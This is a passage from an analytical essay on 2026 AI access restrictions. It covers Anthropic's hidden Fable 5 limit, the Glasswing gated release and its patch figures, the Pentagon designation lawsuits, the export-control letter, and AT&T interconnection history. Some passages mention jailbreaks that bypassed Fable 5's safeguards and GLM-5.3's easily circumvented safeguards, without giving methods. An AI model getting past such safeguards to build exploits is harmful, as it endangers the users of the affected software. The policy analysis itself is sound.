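### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release, some of it from people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Will Brown, who leads research at the start-up Prime Intellect, felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

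Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. Requests about frontier development would go to Opus 4.8, as requests in the other three areas already did. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The change had barely begun when the company switched Fable 5 off altogether to comply with the US export-control order of 12 June.

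The reversal made the limit visible but left it in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. The reversal is weak evidence about motive, because an honest company that had made a mistake and a company protecting its market could both have given up the secrecy and kept the limit. Outsiders learned of the hidden limit from Anthropic's own system card, which counts somewhat in the company's favour, though the main announcement listed only the other three restrictions.

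On balance, the limits on cybersecurity and biology look like safety measures that Anthropic made too broad in its hurry. The limit on distillation serves both safety and business, and the evidence does not show which matters more. The limit on frontier development looks most like a competitive restriction. Anthropic may sincerely fear faster progress elsewhere, but that fear does not explain why the rule applied to rivals however careful they were and exempted the company with the best model.

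### Secret evidence and honest error

A detailed demonstration that a model can help to make a weapon might help someone to make one. Developers therefore have a good reason to withhold some of the evidence that the first test requires, and a dishonest developer can give the same reason. Anthropic defends its biology safeguards partly by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Readers can check that the assessment exists, but not the intelligence behind it. An independent examiner could help by reviewing the secret material, as a judge reviews classified evidence in private. The public would then have to trust the examiner, whose independence would matter as much as that of the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill.

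The tests also don't show whether someone who honestly believes a restriction is needed is right. A restriction could specify the harm it is meant to prevent, treat everyone alike, allow appeals and bind whoever imposed it, yet guard against a danger that does not exist. A rushed and clumsy restriction could fail half the tests and still prevent a massacre. Later events might not settle the matter either. If nobody uses Fable 5 to make a weapon, the classifiers may have stopped an attack, or perhaps nobody capable of one ever tried.

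A restriction based on an honest mistake may last longer than a dishonest one, because people who believe in a restriction have little reason to look for evidence against it. Anthropic narrowed its biology limit because it already knew the limit was too broad. It has no comparable way to discover that its basic estimate of the danger is wrong unless outsiders can repeat the tests. An expiry date would help by forcing the company to justify the restriction again with newer evidence, but none of the four restrictions has one.

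## What restricting access has achieved, and what it has concentrated

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of gated release, offers the best evidence so far on what limiting access achieves, because people can count the software flaws that defenders repaired while access was restricted, though not any attacks the restriction prevented. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it was giving only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model.

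Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

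On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October it was claiming at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from the programme's first four months, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Outsiders cannot check most of these figures or tell how many of the flaws the partners fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own software without leaving any public trace. Outsiders can see only the work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for this work, but the count also includes flaws found by its other Claude models.

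| Stage | Open-source flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer, with 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. KIberblick traced the difference to how a fix is defined. The lower number covers flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", and the higher one covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report.

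The higher number is the better measure of patching. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) put that number at 421 in early September, so maintainers released about 200 fixes in the following two months. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic does not know how many people have done so.

The main shortage is of people to check and fix the flaws. In May some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow its reports to give them more time to write patches. Some of the reports also wasted their time. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

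Companies that repaired their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is more visible repairs than the open-source work produced in seven months, though Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were, so they may have been easier to fix.

### Judging the programme without a comparison group

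Glasswing might have helped defenders in two ways. Mythos Preview might have found flaws they would otherwise have missed, and keeping the model from everyone else might have given defenders time to make repairs. Only the second benefit would come from restricting access. Anthropic did not set aside a group of similar organisations without access for comparison, so the figures cannot show whether Glasswing helped in either way.

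Mozilla's tests of its Firefox browser come closest to a before-and-after comparison for the model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. It may also have searched harder the second time, but such a large difference makes it likely that the stronger model helped. Mozilla would have found the same flaws if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone at the same time, but it would have lost the time to fix them before attackers could look for them with the same tool.

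Other people would have found some of the flaws anyway. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November VulnCheck had counted more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger, which it attributes to long delays during which someone else finds the same flaw.

VulnCheck also knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But one would also expect few attacks if defenders had patched the flaws in time, so the number doesn't show which explanation is right.

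### How long a gate holds

The head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model without anyone's approval. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. The first open one arrived in less than three months. In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that its safeguards were easy to get round. Restricting access had given defenders a little less than five months, counted from the April announcement.

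Whether GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview is less certain. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on a combined index of cybersecurity tests from the research group Epoch AI, and that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives early 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI had also estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would make it harder than usual to match.

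*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures for general ability. It measures how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI had earlier found similar lags, of four months for the first part of 2026 and an average of about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*).

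These lags depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot study in advance. The lag can also differ between abilities. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from December in overall ability and one from February in cybersecurity. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

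Kimi K3, the July model that came close to the US frontier in general performance, was much further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. Yet in one attempt out of ten, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Even a weaker model can evidently cause trouble for a poorly defended organisation.

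Restricting access also works only if every capable developer does it. Z.ai and the makers of Kimi are Chinese, but Amazon is American, and Mistral, which released the weights of its Large 4 model in October, is French. Any one of them could end a head start, even if all the others restricted access.

### What one more release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people who want to restrict open models should estimate this risk, and found that most studies of misuse had not done so. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them, because it thought the evidence of marginal risk was insufficient.

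For cybersecurity, that evidence is now out of date. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, so the model mainly makes it cheaper and available to people without the skill.

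Researchers have not shown how much actual harm follows. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the question after "Black October", a month when security researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws. Lambert saw the strain on the people responding as a sign of "the system working". A wave of disclosures may mean that defenders are finding more flaws, but it does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how many of those needed an open model.

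The 2024 question is still the right one to ask about a single release, but it can mislead when applied to a series of releases. Suppose that each of five open models makes an attack 10 per cent cheaper than the one before. Each developer can fairly say that its model adds little, because people compare it with the tools that already exist, including the earlier models. Together, the five models cut the cost of the attack by 41 per cent.

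The same reasoning counts against keeping old restrictions in place. Once attackers can download GLM-5.3, withholding an equally capable model from ordinary defenders prevents very little harm. The case for restricting a model is strongest while that model is well ahead of anything attackers can get, and the restriction should be reviewed whenever a comparable open model appears.

### What a head start is worth

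How much a head start of a few months helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose important software contains 1,000 serious flaws when a gated release begins, and defenders fix 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. About 512 flaws are left after three months (1,000 × 0.8³) and 262 after six, so doubling the head start from three months to six roughly halves the remaining danger.

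But software changes constantly, and programmers introduce new flaws. The table shows what happens if they add 100 a month, and if defenders fix only 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each month.

| Monthly repairs | New flaws each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | None | 512 | 262 |
| 20 per cent | 100 | 756 | 631 |
| 5 per cent | None | 857 | 735 |
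| 5 per cent | 100 | 1,143 | 1,265 |

If repairs are fast but new flaws keep appearing, the number of unfixed flaws never falls below 500, because at that point defenders fix 100 a month and programmers add 100. If repairs are slow, defenders have more flaws at the end of the head start than at the beginning. Restricting access for longer would then help them only if they used the time to speed up their repairs.

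Glasswing's open-source work looks closer to the slow case. The roughly 200 patches from September and October equalled less than 5 per cent of the number of reported flaws still open in November. This probably understates the pace of patching, since maintainers had received many of those reports only weeks earlier. Partners who own their code may be much closer to the fast case, but they have not published enough to tell.

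The example also treats all flaws as equally dangerous. Defenders who fix the most dangerous ones first reduce the risk faster than the table shows, but an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a repair can point attackers to the flaw before users are protected, so the last days before an update arrives may be the most dangerous.

### What money and chips concentrate

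Glasswing concentrated use of one model for a short time. About 50 organisations had access in April and about 200 from June. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, but blocked most of the cyber abilities that had justified restricting the earlier model.

The ability to build such models was concentrated long before the programme began. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. Chips and staff were the largest expenses. By most estimates, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own more than half of the world's AI computing power. Three of these five were launch partners in Glasswing, as were Nvidia and Broadcom, which design AI chips.

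If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, more people would have used it, but Anthropic would still have owned it. If the company had published the weights, rivals would have benefited considerably, but only those with billions of dollars to spend could have trained the model's successor. Restrictions on use are therefore a minor cause of the concentration among developers, much smaller than the cost of training.

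This conclusion does not apply to restrictions that affect how rivals build models. Limits on distillation block a cheap way to catch up, and controls on chip exports are meant to keep Chinese developers behind. Anthropic's limit on using Fable 5 for frontier research is another such restriction. These measures could widen a lead gained by spending more, but nobody has measured by how much.

Developers also get to use their models before their customers do. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it began using an early version of Mythos Preview in February to look for flaws in open-source software. That was about two months before it announced Glasswing, though many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then. The public got Fable 5 about four months after Anthropic's staff started. Safety restrictions explain part of that delay, but a company also needs time to finish and test a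 product.

Most measurements of the open-closed lag start on the day a closed model becomes public, so they leave out the time its developer spent using it internally. If the developer of the best closed model had used it internally for two months before release, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would become about five months. The public learns of an internal lead only when a company chooses to reveal it, so the current lead could be longer or shorter.

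### Who chose the organisations to protect

The first Glasswing partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic added more of them in June, among about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. But Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, and at that point no more than about one in a thousand of them had the model.

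Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because repairing a widely used program also protects many people outside Glasswing. The approach does less for a hospital or water company that runs its own unusual software, since no partner will repair that software.

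It also favours organisations that are already large. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security to other companies. Early access to the strongest model for finding flaws could help them win customers from smaller competitors, though whether it did is unknown.

The fact that one company drew up the list matters more than the list itself. The Stimson Center had worried about this kind of precedent. Excluded organisations could ask only Anthropic for a place, and voters in the countries concerned had no say in which of their utilities got access first. A public body would have had a better claim to make that choice, though it might have taken much of the five months to decide.

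Anthropic seems to have seen the difficulty. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might ideally run such work "in the medium term". In October it instead moved the existing partners into the highest tier of its own verification programme.

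## How the US government used access restrictions in 2026

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous model, as long as it uses that power only to reduce the danger. The Trump administration used security powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February and March it moved to bar the company's Claude models from government and military work as a security risk. In June it forbade the company to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Courts have examined the earlier decision in detail, including the motives behind it. The government withdrew the June restriction after 18 days.

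### The dispute over military use of Claude

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks out and attacks a target by itself. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two bans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

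On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

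Anthropic refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth argued on democratic grounds, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and writing that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". People who worry about a few companies controlling AI could agree with much of this argument. But the Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The courts had to decide whether a supplier that refuses the government's terms is also a threat to national security.

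### What judges concluded about motive

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed it out of fear that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

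On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on the older law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the criticism. Lin found that Anthropic had met its burden and the government had not.

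Much of her evidence came from the government's own files. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about their contract talks, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force, and had recorded no supply-chain concern before March.

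The government's technical case had weakened too. Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By August nobody disputed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's own systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded in the ruling that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance".

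On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point that Anthropic meant no harm by saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

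The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. This conflicts with Lin's finding of retaliation, although the majority had "no quarrel" with how she applied the older law's narrower definition.

The timing is little help in deciding which court was right, because Anthropic refused the terms and criticised them in the same public statement. The government's best evidence is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. Its case is weakest on the breadth of the measures. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency did, or why a military contractor should be unable to use Claude for unrelated work. Those wider measures look like punishment, but the narrower exclusion, the only measure before the appeals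 court, could plausibly have followed from the contract dispute alone.

The opacity of AI does not easily explain even the narrower exclusion, because the competing models that the Pentagon was free to buy instead are also opaque. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

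Both laws require the department to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the files about which alternatives officials had considered. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the Pentagon had given itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. The appeals court's majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to examining every contractor's use of the model.

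Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. The power to apply that label could therefore discourage other developers from setting limits even if officials never used it again.

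On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Writing on 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in place. Lin's ruling against the other measures was also still in effect after the September decision (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

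### The executive order of 2 June

While its lawyers defended the designation, the administration was working with Anthropic on Mythos Preview, the model the company had given to selected defenders in April. Amodei met senior White House officials that month, and according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use the model. Officials also began to write a general policy for models with similar abilities.

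An early draft of Trump's executive order asked developers to give the government access to these models up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

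The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes review of new models voluntary. It directs officials to design a "voluntary framework" with developers, and states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. Press coverage left it unclear whether developers had to comply. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) reported that companies "would be required" to submit their models "on a voluntary review basis".

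That protection limits only what officials can do under that section. The order elsewhere preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so an official who wanted to stop a release could still look for another statute that allows it. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

The framework depends on gated release. A developer would give the government its model up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with officials. The public would get access later, but the order does not specify when. The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Keeping the test secret may stop developers from training a model to pass it, but also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government treats all developers alike.

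The order does address one weakness of Anthropic's programme, which at first included few healthcare organisations or utilities. It directs the cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted two models by other means.

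### The export-control order of 12 June

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter. Export-control regulations let officials use such a letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first publishing a rule for the whole industry. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how the letter worked.

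A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. The requirement could apply to the company's own foreign staff, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

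The letter followed a warning about Fable 5's safeguards. According to public reports, a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way to bypass them, known as a jailbreak. The jailbroken model could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

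Mayer Brown identifies several ways the letter departed from past practice. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated sending requests to a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

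The letter's scope was also new, because its licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world, whatever their nationality or occupation. One of its two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Mayer Brown thinks this risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for answering it with a worldwide licence requirement.

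The government relaxed the restriction in two stages:

- *26 June.* A second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic announced that the government had approved a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off.
- *30 June.* Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

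The second stage came with conditions, according to a letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department kept the option to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

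The restriction on two existing models thus ended with Anthropic making a commitment about models it had not yet built. The June executive order had made cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to cooperate while its best products were unavailable. Companies will find it hard to treat the department's later requests as purely optional.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. The government had requested this but not ordered it, and OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were. The company called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Altman wrote that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

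The administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which counts against the idea that it restricted only a company it disliked. But OpenAI could plan a limited launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 when customers around the world were already using it. The difference may have an innocent explanation. GPT-5.6 was not yet public, so delaying it was enough, while anyone who knew of the Fable 5 jailbreak could already use it.

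According to one claim, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos were about equal on expert cybersecurity tasks, scoring 71 and 69 per cent. If the figures are right, OpenAI had a model of similar ability, and cutting off Anthropic's would have done less to keep such abilities from foreign spies. That could be another sign of unequal treatment, but it would not prove favouritism, because the scores measure what the models can do, while the June order followed a report that someone had got round Fable 5's safeguards. A fair comparison would also have to include how easily an attacker could get round OpenAI's safeguards.

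The Commerce Department could have avoided much of this doubt by publishing a technical threshold that applied to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests the department might still publish one once it has worked out which model features concern it.

### Security response or leverage

The letter may have been a hurried response to a real weakness. Officials had heard that a public model could help people attack software, and they had few legal tools to respond. An export-control letter was quick, and an emergency could explain why it was so broad. The government restored access for selected defenders after two weeks and for everyone else a few days later. None of the reported conditions concerned autonomous weapons, surveillance or the Pentagon contract. If the administration had been using access to the models to win its dispute over those issues, it would probably have asked for something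 in return.

The letter may also have been leverage over Anthropic, which was suing the government. On 3 June, nine days before the letter, the Pentagon had refused to reconsider the supply-chain designation. In February, Trump had threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help agencies phase out its products. The letter restricted only Anthropic, stretched the department's authority in several ways, and did not include the detailed evidence the company needed to answer it.

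The first reading better fits the conditions and the quick withdrawal. The main support for the second is the earlier dispute, in which a judge found that officials had used a security power to retaliate. That history makes a pretext more likely, but a different department made the June decision, and it did so after a specific warning. On the available evidence, the letter looks more like an overbroad emergency measure than a continuation of the Pentagon's campaign. Officials may have had both aims, or may have found the leverage useful without having sought it.

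This assessment could change depending on how severe the jailbreak was and which company reported it. Severity matters more, because a trivial jailbreak would make the emergency hard to believe. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but a competitor would have had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, even if its warning was true.

The legal limits of the power are also uncertain. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The letter's withdrawal may have left a court with nothing to overturn. If so, the government can use the power again without a judge having decided whether the law grants it.

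### What allies learned

The June letter made no distinction between allies and adversaries, cutting off people in London and Tokyo as completely as people in Beijing. The organisations that Anthropic described as approved on 26 June were all American. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which probably did not reassure people who depended on US permission to use the models.

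The Pentagon ran Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach, so the company did not have the kill switch over the US military that the Pentagon had feared. Most foreign customers lack this protection because they use Claude on servers that Anthropic controls. An allied government could ask to run a copy of the model on its own secure machines, as the Pentagon did, but the US government could refuse to let the copy leave the country.

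A European hospital would have more independence with an open-weight model from Mistral or a Chinese developer, but it might have to accept a weaker system. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their systems depended on the suspended models and to prepare for similar orders. Foreign customers who followed that advice would have a reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup. Each time the US government withdraws access from its allies, it encourages them to adopt models it cannot restrict, including Chinese ones.

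## Older technologies in which safety and control were joined or separated

Companies and governments only recently began restricting frontier AI models, but the same argument about safety and control has a much longer history in telephones, air travel, encryption, nuclear power and printing. The people who controlled each technology warned that it would be dangerous in other hands, and each time they eventually lost some of their control.

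### Telephones

Until the late 1960s, AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, forbade its customers to attach any device it had not supplied. It warned that outside equipment could harm the network. Its subsidiary Western Electric made almost all the equipment customers were allowed to use, so the rule also protected a monopoly.

AT&T applied the rule even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. The manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948 and lost in 1955. The FCC accepted that the cup did no physical damage, but thought that muffled speech impaired the service. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956). It reasoned that a caller could muffle the sound just as well with a cupped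 hand, and that nobody outside the conversation was affected. The judges also thought it "inherently unfair" that AT&T could sell its devices until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

AT&T revised its rule but still barred devices that linked the network to other systems. One was the Carterfone, a cradle for a telephone handset that let a caller talk to someone on a two-way radio. AT&T argued that a company responsible for the whole network needed absolute control over every part of it. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found the device harmless and struck down the rule because it banned harmless and harmful devices alike. The decision left AT&T free to block equipment that caused real harm and to propose technical standards.

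The company instead required customers to connect outside equipment through a protective device that only a telephone company could supply. Anyone who bought from a competitor therefore also had to pay the telephone company.

The danger AT&T described was real. *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (National Academy of Sciences, 1970) describes the conclusion of a panel, convened to study the question for the FCC, that uncontrolled connection would harm the network, for example through hazardous voltages or excessively strong signals. The panel included executives from AT&T and its research laboratory, as well as engineers from computer companies. It also found that engineers could specify these harms clearly enough for people with ordinary technical skills to prevent them. The panel concluded that AT&T's protective devices would work, and so would published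 standards with properly enforced certification.

The FCC chose to set standards, and under its Part 68 rules, adopted in 1975, customers could plug in any type of equipment registered as meeting the technical limits. The rules also covered the telephone companies' own equipment, though almost everything they already had in use was exempt. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). One judge dissented because he feared the change would raise households' telephone bills.

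The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists four harms that Part 68 protected the network against: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to equipment, faults in billing machines, and worse service for people who were not on the call. It also credits the rules with creating a competitive market in cheap telephones, modems and other equipment.

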